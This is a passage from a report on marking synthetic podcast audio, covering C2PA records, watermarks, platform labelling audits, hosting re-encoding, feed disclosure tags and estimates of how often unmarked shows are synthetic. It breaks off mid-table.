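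Showing where the edit occurred helps much less here than with a photograph. Noise removal affects the whole recording, so the record would correctly mark all forty minutes as AI-processed. A guest who regretted a remark could point to the label and claim the software invented it. Young and colleagues warn that people already use the results of AI checks to dismiss authentic content, and cite reporting from Iran.

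A more specific label would help. Since C2PA gives enhanced and generated recordings different values, an app could display "cleaned up with AI" for the café interview and "AI-generated" for a synthetic show. That would fit Betella's substance test, which exempts clean-up from disclosure. But it would also give forgers a reason to describe larger changes as clean-up, since nothing verifies that the signer chose the right value. Enhancers that regenerate the voice make the distinction even less clear.

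Apps could also offer an audio version of the original thumbnail that Young and colleagues recommend for images. The producer would include a short passage from the unprocessed recording for listeners to compare with the published version. Listeners would hear whether the software had removed traffic noise or changed the speaker's words, but only in the passage the producer chose.

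## Field tests of what survives upload, re-encoding and re-hosting

A mark can inform or mislead listeners only if it reaches the app they use. To measure how often marks do, journalists and academics have posted AI-generated images and videos on social platforms and counted how many the platforms labelled. In each of the three audits between October 2025 and September 2026, the platforms together left more than a third of the files unlabelled.

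Nobody appears to have published the same test for podcasts, so the evidence on marked audio is indirect and comes from what hosting companies and apps disclose about how they handle files.

### Audits on social platforms

For its first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, spent three weeks putting up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app generator but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

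That same month, reporters tested whether the signed record itself survived upload. They made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a C2PA record naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the eight kept the record, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and they had to open the video's description to see the words "Altered or synthetic content". A single video cannot give a failure rate, but the result suggests that deleting the record was normal practice.

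Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) report the newest audit in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026 they generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools, posted them to four platforms and checked for labels a day later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

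| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 videos |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 files |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 files |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 files |

Instagram's score rose from 14% in March to 82% in September. The two audits used different files, but in September Instagram labelled all five files made with tools from Google, Meta or OpenAI, the only companies whose tools Indicator had used for the March audit. Instagram had probably changed how it detects AI content, so the March figure was out of date by September.

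### Where the label was lost

Some generators add no mark that software can read. Rijsbosch and colleagues found only a visible logo on the two files they made with Luma. Practice also changes from year to year. In 2025, The Washington Post reported that the developer version of Sora added no signed record, but the Sora video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through OpenAI's developer site in 2026 had one.

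Other files carried a mark that the platform did not look for. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, examined the results of Indicator's second audit. Google and OpenAI put the digital source type inside a C2PA record, while Meta put the same value in an ordinary, unsigned photo tag. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised files from OpenAI and Meta but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA record.

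If the three companies supplied similar numbers of files, these mismatches explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, because each could read marks from two of the three generators. The score is therefore a poor measure of how often marks survive an upload, and it would fall if the auditor added more files from the generator whose marks the platform could not read.

A platform can also read a mark, add a label and then delete the mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original signals were gone. The label then works only on that platform, and anyone who saves the video and reposts it elsewhere is posting an unmarked file. Only TikTok consistently wrote a new C2PA record into files it had labelled, much as a podcast host could re-sign an episode after adding an advertisement. YouTube's downloads sometimes contained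 C2PA data.

The signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools read did survive. This fits the assessment by Young and colleagues that watermarks withstand more changes than signed records, but the sample was tiny, with only four of the 17 files carrying Google's SynthID watermark. Evidence from individual cases is mixed. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that a hoax picture of US senator Mitch McConnell kept its SynthID watermark through screenshots and sharing on several platforms. But Reuters found that Meta's checking tool missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU).

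Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Others display it where few people look. In a collection of 10,722 public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were visible without opening the post's description.

Indicator found that whether a label appeared also depended partly on the device it used to upload the file. One possible reason is that a phone or its app compresses the file before sending it, which could remove the mark before the file reaches the platform.

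### What a label count can show

Labels are an imperfect measure of whether marks survive, because platforms also label files for other reasons. In the September audit, YouTube labelled Luma's video and Instagram labelled Luma's image, although neither file had a machine-readable mark. YouTube may have used its own detector, which it introduced in May 2026. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* describes YouTube's decision to label such videos even if their creators don't disclose them.

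On Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms that show who applied an AI label, Rijsbosch and colleagues traced about 40% of the labels on public posts to the creator. A survey of existing posts therefore mixes disclosure by creators with automatic detection. Test uploads avoid this problem because the auditor knows that nobody declared the file as AI.

The test uploads are few and not independent. YouTube labeled five of eight, which would put its true labeling rate anywhere from about 24% to 91% if the eight were a random sample. The real uncertainty is wider, because files from the same generator tend to succeed or fail together. Auditors therefore learn more from adding a generator, a format or a device than from posting another fifty files of the same kind. All 59 September uploads also came from new accounts on a single day, and platforms may treat established accounts differently.

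Auditors also depend on checking tools that can fail. Rijsbosch and colleagues used Google's Gemini app to look for SynthID. Two months earlier, Lead Stories (2026) reported that Gemini was confusing the results of SynthID checks in the same chat. A fix was in place by September, but the error is a reason to start a new chat for each file and to include some files whose correct result is already known.

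### How much carries over to podcasts

These audits checked for marks only on images and video, and Rijsbosch and colleagues leave audio to future work. Their findings on signed records probably also apply to podcast clips on social media, because a captioned clip is a video file and any record it carries would pass through the same upload software as the record on the Sora video.

The watermark findings are harder to apply to audio, because an audio watermark is a different pattern in a different signal, and platforms compress the soundtrack separately from the picture. Even if a SynthID watermark in an image survives a screenshot, we can't infer whether a watermark in a cloned voice would survive two rounds of AAC compression.

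Social platforms convert nearly everything they receive, but some podcast hosts store the producer's file unchanged and serve it directly to the listener's app. A full episode delivered this way could arrive with its signed record complete and a matching hash.

### Which hosts keep the original file

Hosting companies' help pages describe very different practices. Captivate does not modify uploaded audio, and advertises this as an advantage over its competitors. iono.fm's *Podcast audio formats & processing* describes how the company converts every upload into its own set of formats.

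RSS.com converts uploads to 128 kbps MP3s but leaves a file unaltered if it already has that bitrate and the standard sampling rate, according to the company's *Audio Quality Guidelines for podcast episodes*. The same page recommends 96 to 128 kbps for speech, so a podcaster who followed that advice and chose 96 would still have the file re-encoded.

When RSS.com re-encodes an MP3, it copies all the ID3 tags into the new file. An MP3's signed record sits in the ID3 tag, so RSS.com may be preserving signed records unintentionally. A copied record would fail the hash check, which could look worse to a listener than having no record. Nobody has published a test of whether the copied tags include the C2PA data. The engineer 太田 (2025) notes in *【C2PA】ffmpegで変換して署名する* that ffmpeg, a popular free conversion program, appears to discard C2PA data as unknown metadata.

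Simplecast re-encodes high-bitrate MP3s and files in other formats. According to its help page, it re-encodes files at "128Kbps or higher" but leaves MP3s alone at "128Kbps or less", so a 128 kbps MP3 falls under both rules. The same signed file could pass through RSS.com intact but fail hash validation after Simplecast re-encodes it.

Differences in platforms' audio formats can also affect whether a provenance record survives. Apple's *Audio requirements* strongly recommends AAC over MP3 for podcast feeds, preferably in an MP4-type file such as M4A. Spotify requires MP3, according to *Upcoming Changes to Spotify Stats* from the hosting company Libsyn. Libsyn therefore converts each M4A episode to MP3 for Spotify and serves the original everywhere else. If the producer signed the M4A, Apple's listeners could receive a valid record, but Spotify's would receive a converted file that the record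 does not cover.

For single-channel audio at lower sampling rates, Apple recommends 40 to 80 kbps. This is below the minimum of 96 to 128 kbps that Yang and colleagues set for APC, their watermark that carries a signature.

### Apps that play the host's file and apps that make their own

Apple Podcasts, Overcast and many other apps play the file directly from the host, as Libsyn's *The Low Down on Stats and Your Spotify Destination* explains. Any provenance data that survives at the host should therefore reach these listeners.

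Under a "passthrough" agreement, Spotify plays the file from the podcast host's servers. Libsyn has one, and Transistor switched to one in June 2022, according to Transistor's *Spotify passthrough* (2022). Without an agreement, Spotify copies the audio once and serves it from its own servers, as Podnews describes for its own show in *Mythbusting*.

Spotify does not promise that the copies it makes will be byte-identical to the originals. Spotify's *Content Ingestion & Podcast Video Incident Report* says that new episodes' audio and video go through transcoding, which converts media into the formats its apps need. The report mentions no exception for passthrough, in which Spotify plays files from another company's servers, but those files presumably skip transcoding. The distinction affects many shows, because Spotify also runs the podcast hosting service with the most new episodes.

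The incident report does not list the audio formats. For music, Spotify has said it converts each track into several versions, from 320 kbps Ogg Vorbis down to a 24 kbps variety of AAC. If podcasts are converted similarly, some listeners on slow connections hear speech compressed more heavily than in Juvela's tests, which stopped at 32 kbps. Unlike ordinary AAC, the 24 kbps format discards the high frequencies and rebuilds an approximation of them during playback, so a watermark placed there would probably be lost.

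SoundCloud, which hosts podcasts as well as music, removes the highest frequencies from uploads before compressing them to AAC, according to SoundCloud's *Less Is More*. The filtering should do little harm to AudioSeal's watermark, because AudioSeal's sampling rate limits it to frequencies below 8,000 hertz. A filter meant to be inaudible would normally remove only frequencies well above that.

YouTube's feed import changes the file the most, because it produces a new video. YouTube's podcast instructions do not specify what happens to the audio. According to YouTube's *File format for resources*, the platform converts audio from music companies into a variety of formats. Podcasts very likely go through the same kind of process.

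### How inserted advertisements change the file

Dynamic ad insertion invalidates the hash even if the host never re-encodes the recording. An MP3 is a series of short frames, each holding about 26 milliseconds of sound at the usual sampling rate. A host can cut between two frames and insert an advertisement already encoded with the same settings. Because the host doesn't have to decode the recording, the compressed audio on either side of the advertisement is almost unchanged, and any watermark in it remains as readable as before.

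The advertisements in a podcast episode can change daily, so downloads of the same episode a day apart may be different files. Podnews tested whether Spotify downloads an episode again when the file changes, using a show hosted by Buzzsprout, which has a passthrough agreement.

Passthrough gives Spotify's listeners the host's own file, but that file may differ for each listener. Without passthrough, Spotify stores a single copy, including any advertisements it contained when Spotify fetched it. The producer's hash won't match that copy either, but Spotify could sign each stored version once for everyone who plays it.

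Re-hosting can also leave a valid signature on a pirated copy. If someone downloads a signed episode that contains no inserted advertisements and uploads it to a host that doesn't alter files, every byte stays the same, so the copy passes every C2PA check and its credentials name the original producer. An app that displayed only "verified" would give listeners no sign that the copy was pirated. To catch it, the app would have to compare the signer's identity with the owner of the feed.

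### The missing test for podcasts

No published study has put signed or watermarked audio through real podcast hosting services and apps and measured what survived. The closest is an informal check described in *Will This Episode Get Reprocessed?*, a podcast episode listed on Audible. The podcaster had noticed a new hosting service "processing" an upload and set out to check whether it was altering the audio, but the check did not involve signatures or watermarks.

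Company documentation and laboratory results together give some predictions that a proper audit could test:

| Route | Signed record made before upload | Watermark like AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Captivate to Apple Podcasts, no inserted advertisements | Valid | Unchanged |
| 96 kbps MP3 on RSS.com | Possibly present, but the hash fails | Readable |
| M4A from Libsyn, played on Spotify | Missing, or the hash fails | Readable |
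| Any host that inserts advertisements | Hash fails, if the record is present | Readable in the episode, and perhaps also in the advertisement |
| Spotify's own copy | Missing, or the hash fails | Readable at normal bitrates, uncertain at the lowest |
| YouTube feed import | Missing, unless YouTube signs the video | Probably readable |

The researchers would need episodes of normal length, some spoken by people, some synthetic and some mixed. They would make unmarked, signed, watermarked, and both signed and watermarked versions of each episode in MP3, M4A and WAV. They would check every file before uploading it, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did, to confirm that any mark later found missing had originally been present.

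Researchers could choose hosts by their share of new episodes, beginning with Spotify for Creators, Spreaker and Buzzsprout. They could pick smaller hosts from a list like the one behind Livewire's *Top Podcast CDNs by Episode Share (January 2026)* (2026), which followed the download links of about 1.9 million new episodes to the servers that deliver the audio. They would run each show once with inserted advertisements and once without, and download every episode on several days and from several countries.

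Testing watermarks takes more files than testing signed records. A signed record's survival depends on the host's software, so a few files for each format and setting should be enough. Watermark survival also depends on the sound, so those tests need many different voices, microphones and kinds of background music. If the watermark survived in all 59 varied episodes sent through one route, the researchers could be 95% confident that the failure rate for similar episodes was below 5%.

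For each download, testers would separately record whether the bytes had changed, whether the provenance record was still there, whether its signature and hash passed, whether a decoder found the watermark, and what the app showed the listener. The social media audits mostly recorded only what the app showed, so explaining their results took further investigation.

When the podcast's host serves the audio, researchers can download it from the link in the feed. Spotify's own copies are harder to collect. The company encrypts music files before delivering them, and if it does the same with podcasts, researchers would have to record the app's output. The recording could show whether a watermark survived, but not whether Spotify had kept a signed record. On YouTube, researchers could download their own videos through the creator's account, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did.

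The checking tools already exist. AudioSeal's public decoder runs on an ordinary computer, so there is no limit on the number of checks. OpenAI offers a web page and an API that check for C2PA records and SynthID watermarks in MP3, WAV, FLAC and several other audio formats. It does not list M4A among them, and the tool recognises only output from OpenAI's own tools. Gemini can check audio from Google's generators, but its daily limit would slow a large test.

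The researchers should then upload the downloaded files again, as whole episodes on a second host and as short clips on social media, because people repost podcasts in both ways. They should also check the original episodes again some months later. Spotify sometimes re-processes old episodes to suit changes in its playback systems, so a mark could disappear even if the podcaster hasn't changed the file.

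## Counts of who marks, checks and displays synthetic audio

A mark helps listeners only if someone adds it, a tool reads it and an app shows the result. Several large voice and music companies began marking their audio in mid-2026, but examples of signed human-made audio are much harder to find. Podcast companies have mostly chosen a simpler method, an unsigned statement by the producer.

### Voice and music generators

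ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech and cloned voices, began watermarking its audio with Google DeepMind's SynthID in June 2026. The first stage covered speech generated by free users (Fletcher, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*). The company planned to add every subscription tier, along with music, sound effects and dubbing, in July (ElevenLabs, *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, 2026). Bulk podcast publishers are more likely to be paying customers, so the first stage probably covered few of their episodes.

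Audio that ElevenLabs generated before June lacks the watermark, and podcast episodes stay online for years. Podnews' *AI in podcasts* describes *Token Count*, a weekly show whose creator uses Google's Gemini to write the scripts and ElevenLabs to voice the characters. The show had been running for three months by spring 2026, so its early episodes cannot contain the watermark. ElevenLabs also offers other companies' models, and their output generally has no watermark, according to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*.

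Fletcher claims that the watermark survives trimming and speed changes, and that nobody can copy it onto audio from another source. If so, it improves on AudioSeal, which failed tests of both speed changes and copying. But Fletcher gives no test results, and both claims need independent testing. ElevenLabs also uses C2PA records and hopes to register SynthID as a C2PA soft binding, so that a tool could use the watermark to recover a lost record.

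OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to audio from ChatGPT and its developer service on 31 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI puts both a watermark and a signed C2PA record on its images, but only the watermark on its audio. An app that reads only C2PA records would therefore find no record in ChatGPT audio. OpenAI also warns that coverage varies with the product, the model and how the user exports the file.

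The music generator Suno started with signed records instead. It attaches a C2PA record to each newly downloaded song, identifying it as AI-generated, but songs downloaded before the rollout have none. The company says the label "travels with the file wherever it's shared", which is too optimistic because social platforms often delete such records from images and videos. Suno announced in August that it would adopt watermarking and fingerprinting, but Engadget calls the details vague in *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable*.

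Google uses both kinds of mark. Hanna (2026), in *Introducing Credentio*, reports that nearly 40 Google products have together applied C2PA to tens of billions of files, including audio. Hanna does not break this total down, so the figure does not show how much speech has a signed record from Gemini or NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations.

| Generator | Watermark in audio | Signed record in audio | Known gaps |
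|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | SynthID, from June 2026 | Uses C2PA; coverage of audio unspecified | Audio from before June; most third-party models |
| OpenAI | SynthID, from 31 July 2026 | No | Older audio; unsupported products and export methods |
| Google | SynthID | Yes, on an unknown share | No separate figures for speech |
| Suno | Announced in August 2026 | Yes | Songs downloaded before the rollout |

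The publisher of an open-weight speech model, such as Resemble AI's Chatterbox, never sees what users generate, so it cannot count the watermarked files. Users can also delete the watermarking step, so a count of open-weight models with built-in watermarks would overstate how much of their output is watermarked.

A single large producer can also change the totals. The man who makes more than 2,000 podcasts a day produces the equivalent of about 3% of Livewire Labs' daily episode count. If he switched from a watermarked voice to an unmarked one, the number of marked episodes would fall by thousands a week, even if no generator changed its policy.

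### Public checking tools

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS published a census of the tools that AI companies offer the public for checking whether content came from their systems. Seven of the thirteen companies covered did not appear to have a dedicated tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. This test used images, so it does not show how well the tools work on voices.

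The census was not a sample of voice generators either. Indicator chose mainly companies large enough to fall under a California law that applies from one million users. Most of them, including Microsoft, Adobe and Midjourney, are not audio specialists. ElevenLabs and Suno were the two dedicated audio generators, and both now offer a checking tool on their own websites. The bigger difficulty for audio is that each tool covers only one company's output:

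| Checking tool | What it looks for in audio | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Its own watermark, then signs of its own voices | Users must sign in |
| OpenAI's *Content provenance* | SynthID from OpenAI's tools | 60 seconds per file through the developer service |
| Google's Gemini | SynthID from Google's tools | 100 MB per file; about ten audio checks a day |
| Meta | Its own watermark, Content Seal | Still a preview |
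| Suno | Suno's signed record | 100 MB per file; limited number of requests |

Other new tools do not accept audio. According to the EBU (2026), TikTok's public checker takes images and videos, and Nvidia's demonstration tool takes only videos.

Companies that use the same watermarking technology cannot always read each other's marks. ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Google all use SynthID, but ElevenLabs says that Gemini, Google Search and Chrome cannot yet detect its version. Simons reported that Google's separate SynthID Detector reads several other companies' watermarks, which may have narrowed this gap. Without a shared detector, someone who doesn't know which generator made a suspicious clip has to try each tool in turn.

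ElevenLabs' tool looks for a watermark and, if it finds none, uses a classifier to detect ElevenLabs audio, so a positive result does not always mean that it found a watermark. ElevenLabs gives the classifier's precision as 99% on unmodified files, meaning that 99% of the files it flagged were from ElevenLabs. It also detected 80% of ElevenLabs files. Precision depends on how common ElevenLabs audio is among the files tested. If half of the test files were from ElevenLabs, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, if only 5% of the podcasts checked used an ElevenLabs voice, precision would fall to about 84%, and roughly one in six positive results would be wrong. Users could judge a result better if the tool showed which method produced it.

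OpenAI's developer service is also poorly suited to checking podcasts. It checks images for C2PA records but audio only for SynthID, and it accepts audio files of up to 60 seconds. An aggregator would have to cut a 45-minute episode into at least 45 pieces. If all 60,000 new episodes a day were that long, it would need 2.7 million requests a day to look for one company's watermark. OpenAI strictly limits requests and considers applications for higher limits case by case.

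Suno's service suits podcast distribution better because it accepts a link to an audio file, and every podcast feed contains such links. But it checks for a signed record attached to the file as a whole, so it would probably not find a Suno song that a producer had mixed into an episode and exported without the song's record.

### Products that pass C2PA's tests

C2PA launched a conformance programme in June 2025 to check whether products implement the standard correctly. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). C2PA gives no separate figure for audio. Passing does not mean that a product signs audio. OpenAI, for example, has a conforming generator but adds no C2PA records to its synthetic speech.

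Counting products can also make adoption look broader than it is. Google alone had nearly 40 conforming products by August. Even if the list had doubled since May, Google would account for more than a third of it. The list also includes tools that only read records. One is from SoundPatrol, a music forensics company that says it is the first in its industry to offer a conforming checker. Its tool could help a record label examine a file but would not sign any audio.

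Membership figures are even less informative. In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of the standard. Wondrasek (2026), in *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, gives a similar figure for membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, and notes that joining requires a commitment to the cause rather than a tested product. Companies can use C2PA without going through the programme, so the gap between 6,000 organisations and 31 companies does not prove that the rest have nothing working. But a membership total cannot show how many organisations sign audio, or how often.

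### Signed recordings of people

The clearest example of a publisher routinely signing its output is in video. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025. The IPTC calls it the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely. Viewers can find the signed files on a special page of the broadcaster's website. Two bulletins a day make about 60 files a month, compared with some 1.9 million new podcast episodes.

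The signature mainly protects the broadcaster from impersonation. The broadcaster's certificate is on the IPTC's list of verified news publishers, so a checking tool that uses the list can tell a real bulletin from an imitation. Quinn (2025), in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*, presents misrepresentation of publishers as the problem signing should solve, and argues that proving what is real is easier than detecting what is fake. A publisher's signature proves who issued the bulletin but not that a person read it.

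Other broadcasters have worked on tools for signing content as they publish it. The Stamping Your Content project, involving the BBC, Ireland's RTÉ, Finland's Yle and others, set out to build open-source software that adds C2PA records to video. Several of them also run radio stations and could probably apply what they learned to radio programmes and podcasts, but the IPTC describes only video.

Wondrasek lists cameras and phones as signing devices. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photograph by default, and Sony announced its PXW-Z300 as the first camcorder with built-in C2PA signing. Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs only pictures made or edited with generative AI. The Sony camcorder is the closest to an audio recorder, because a hash of a whole video file also covers its soundtrack. A podcast made from that soundtrack would still need its own record.

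Wondrasek also cites a Reuters Institute estimate that fewer than 1% of news images or videos published worldwide have C2PA metadata. The estimate does not cover audio, and Wondrasek does not explain how the institute reached it. The figure is still more useful than a membership total because it gives the share of files that are signed.

C2PA advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously. Because so few podcasts are signed, following this advice would mean being cautious about nearly every human-made episode.

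### Declarations in podcast feeds

Podcast companies have tried the simpler approach of asking producers whether they used AI. Spreaker, owned by the US radio company iHeartMedia, added a disclosure checkbox to its dashboard at the end of 2025. According to Betella's *AI Disclosure in Podcasting*, a notice then appeared on the podcast's public page and in the episode description, but Spreaker did not include the answer in the RSS feed. In early March 2026, Betella's company, RSS.com, began including producers' answers in the feed, where any app can read them. Spreaker adopted the same format a few days later.

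The format uses `podcast:txt`, a general-purpose tag for information that does not yet have its own tag. RSS.com records the producer's answer as yes, no or not yet answered. If the producer has not answered, RSS.com writes nothing, so that old episodes do not carry a claim nobody made.

This declaration has no signature, which matters less than it might seem because the AI label in a C2PA record is also just a statement by the signer. Unlike a signed record, the declaration sits in the feed, so the host can insert advertisements or re-encode the audio without breaking it. However, nothing ties the declaration to a particular recording.

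Betella calls the disclosure "verifiable" because anyone can inspect the feed, but inspection can confirm only that a producer answered no, not that the answer is true. Betella compares the system to Apple's label for explicit content, which has relied on producers' good faith for two decades. The comparison is weak if an AI label makes a show lose listeners or advertising. John McDermott of Caloroga Shark Media, which uses AI in its productions, told Podnews that he was happy to disclose it but did not want to be "unnecessarily penalized". If apps hid or demoted shows whose producers answered yes, producers would have a reason to answer no or leave the question blank.

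A blank answer is hard to interpret because an app cannot tell a producer who avoided the question from one who last logged in years ago. Betella says a blank should count as no declaration, since many producers have never seen the question, but also describes not answering as "a deliberate silence".

The Podcast Standards Project's *AI Content Disclosure in Podcasting* shows how other hosts could adopt the three answers. It recommends that every host ask the same question, "Does this episode include AI content?", with a note telling producers to disclose AI that performs but not AI that only helps with production. The question is broader than the note, so two honest producers could answer differently about similar episodes. For example, the *Podnews Weekly Review* episode that opens with a cloned voice includes AI content, but under Betella's substance test a short introduction needs no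 disclosure.

The proposal also labels whole shows based on the answers for their episodes. A show gets a yes if any episode has a yes, a no if the producer has answered no for every episode, and otherwise no label. This avoids unsupported claims but could produce odd results in an app that filters by show. A human interview programme with 300 episodes would get a yes after one AI-narrated special. If its producer had answered no for 299 episodes and missed one, it would have no label, while the producer of a new synthetic show could get a no by lying about its first three episodes. Filtering by episode would avoid the first problem and much of the second, but it would not stop producers from lying.

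### What apps require and what they show

Apple Podcasts requires producers to disclose AI use in both the audio and the metadata, according to Betella. Unlike a machine-readable mark, a spoken disclosure reaches listeners whatever app they use. It can also survive re-hosting and heavy compression, though a clip from the middle of an episode would leave it out. Like a disclosure in the feed, it depends on the producer's honesty.

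Spotify classifies content as human-created, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated, and prohibits voice cloning without consent. Its most visible labels, announced in August 2026, are "AI Persona" badges for AI profiles that pose as human musicians. The badges were due to appear on profiles, in search results and in playlists from mid-September. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that artists can declare AI personas and that Spotify also reviews profiles itself. The badges describe an artist's public identity, not how the music was made. If Spotify applied the same rule to podcasts, a real journalist who published every episode in a cloned voice would get no badge.

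YouTube shows viewers more. According to YouTube (2026), its AI label now appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on short ones when AI generated or meaningfully altered photorealistic content. For unrealistic, animated or slightly altered content, viewers have to open the description to see the label. YouTube doesn't require creators to disclose AI used for scriptwriting or audio clean-up. These categories do not fit imported podcasts well, because the picture is often just the show's artwork while the voice may be entirely synthetic.

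Dedicated podcast apps could read the new tag in RSS feeds and display it or let listeners filter by it. Betella says this next step depends on more hosts adopting the tag. He says earlier proposals were slowed because apps did not want to support a tag that hosts were not using, and hosts did not want to add one that apps were not showing. Spreaker's adoption helps because it is the second-largest host by new episodes, but the largest, Spotify for Creators, is not among the adopters Betella names.

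### From totals to coverage

Google's total of tens of billions of files doesn't measure coverage, because it has no denominator. Calculating the share of synthetic podcasts that carry a mark would also require knowing how many synthetic podcasts exist, including those from generators that mark nothing. Calculating the share that listeners see labelled would require following the marks to the app.

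Suppose that generators with a marking policy made 60% of synthetic episodes and marked 90% of those, that 95% of the marks survived distribution, and that apps checked and displayed half of the surviving marks. Listeners would then see a label on about 26% of synthetic episodes (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.50). These percentages are invented, but they show why a high figure for one step can be misleading. Making every mark survive would raise the final share by only about one percentage point, while getting every app to check and display marks would double it.

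US telephone companies face a similar problem with caller identity. Since 2021, US regulators have required large carriers to use STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the company where a call starts signs the caller's number and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. Older equipment along the route can drop the signature, much as a podcast host can drop a C2PA record, so counting signatures at the start of calls overstates how many arrive. A valid signature also does not mean that the call is wanted, because a telemarketer can be entitled to use the number. But the company that delivers the calls sees both signed and unsigned ones, so it can measure what share arrive signed.

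Similarly, a researcher could count declarations in podcast feeds without downloading any audio. Podnews counted 189,684 podcasts that published at least one episode in a single week in early 2026. Counting how many of their new episodes answered yes, answered no or gave no answer would give a true coverage rate for declarations, because the denominator would include the episodes with no answer. Measuring honesty would take more work. The researcher could listen to a random sample of 1,000 episodes that answered no and ask their producers for the original recordings. If 50 turned out to be synthetic, the estimated rate of false answers would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points.

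## What can be said about audio that carries no mark

An episode without a mark is less likely to be synthetic, but it still could be. How much less likely depends on what share of synthetic episodes are marked and what share of those marks survive.

### The chance that an unmarked show is synthetic

The calculation needs three quantities: *s*, the share of shows that are synthetic; *m*, the share of synthetic shows marked at generation; and *r*, the share of those marks that survive distribution. Software will find a mark in a fraction *mr* of the synthetic shows and miss the rest. If no human-made show has a mark, the chance that an unmarked show is synthetic is

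P = s(1 − mr) / (1 − smr)

The top of the fraction is the unmarked synthetic shows, and the bottom is all the unmarked shows.

If 400 of 1,000 new shows are synthetic, generators mark 60% of those, and half of the marks survive, software catches 120. That leaves 880 unmarked shows, of which 280 are synthetic. An unmarked show therefore has a 32% chance of being synthetic, compared with 40% before anyone checked. If the marking and survival rates both rise to 95%, software catches 361 shows, and about 39 of the 639 unmarked ones, or 6%, are synthetic.

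These inputs are illustrative. The figure of 400 is close to the 39% of new feeds that the Podcast Index labelled as AI in spring 2026, but nobody has measured the other two rates for podcasts. The result also depends heavily on how common synthetic shows are:

| Synthetic share of all shows | Unmarked shows that are synthetic, if 60% are marked and half the marks survive | If both rates are 95% |
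|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 40% | 32% | 6% |
| 70% | 62% | 19% |

A missing mark multiplies the odds that a show is synthetic by 1 − *mr*. In the first example, the odds fall from 400:600 to 280:600. If half of all marks disappear during distribution, a missing mark at most halves the odds, even if every generator marks everything it produces.

Decoders also make mistakes. A false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 6 of the 600 human-made shows, so in the first example about one in 21 flagged shows would be human-made. If only 50 of the 1,000 shows were synthetic, the decoder would catch 15 of them and wrongly flag nine or ten human-made ones, so nearly 40% of its flags would be wrong. Keeping the rate at 1% for a whole episode requires a much lower rate for each second, because a long episode has many seconds that could each produce a false positive.

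### People who mean to deceive

The formula treats all synthetic shows alike, but people who want to pass off a synthetic voice as human will choose a generator that adds no marks, or remove the marks afterwards. Suppose 360 of the 400 synthetic shows come from publishers with nothing to hide, and the other 40 come from deceivers who leave no marks. If 95% of the 360 are marked and 95% of those keep their marks, software would catch 325 shows, or 81% of the synthetic total. It would catch none of the deceivers' 40, which would make up more than half of the 75 shows it missed.

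Someone judging a suspicious recording of a politician should use the marking rate for people who fake politicians, not the average for all synthetic audio. If that rate is close to zero, a missing mark is almost no help in telling whether the recording is real. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no marks, and expect state actors and organised criminals to be able to defeat every kind of mark.

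Deceivers who avoid marks also give up less audio quality than they used to. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested Qwen3-TTS, an open-weight speech model, by asking listeners to pick the real recording from a pair. They chose the clone in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on the cloning method, and in at most 9% for three other open models. Guessing would have led them to choose the clone half the time. Qwen3-TTS was therefore still detectable in a direct comparison, but a podcast listener has no genuine recording to compare with the clone.

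Bulk publishers who now use a watermarked voice out of convenience may also switch to an unmarked one if apps begin hiding marked shows.

### Trusting only signed recordings

An app could avoid relying on marks in synthetic audio by accepting only shows with a valid signature and a label saying a person made them. This would exclude all 400 synthetic shows, provided none of their publishers signed a false label, but it would also exclude every human-made show without a signature.

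If 1% of human-made podcasts had valid signatures, a higher share than the Reuters Institute estimates for news images and videos, the app would accept six shows and discard 594 honest ones. False signatures would do the most damage while honest ones were rare. The last column below assumes that just four of the 400 synthetic shows, or 1%, carry a signed record that falsely says a person made them:

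| Human-made shows with a valid signature | Honest shows accepted | Honest shows discarded | Share of accepted shows that are synthetic |
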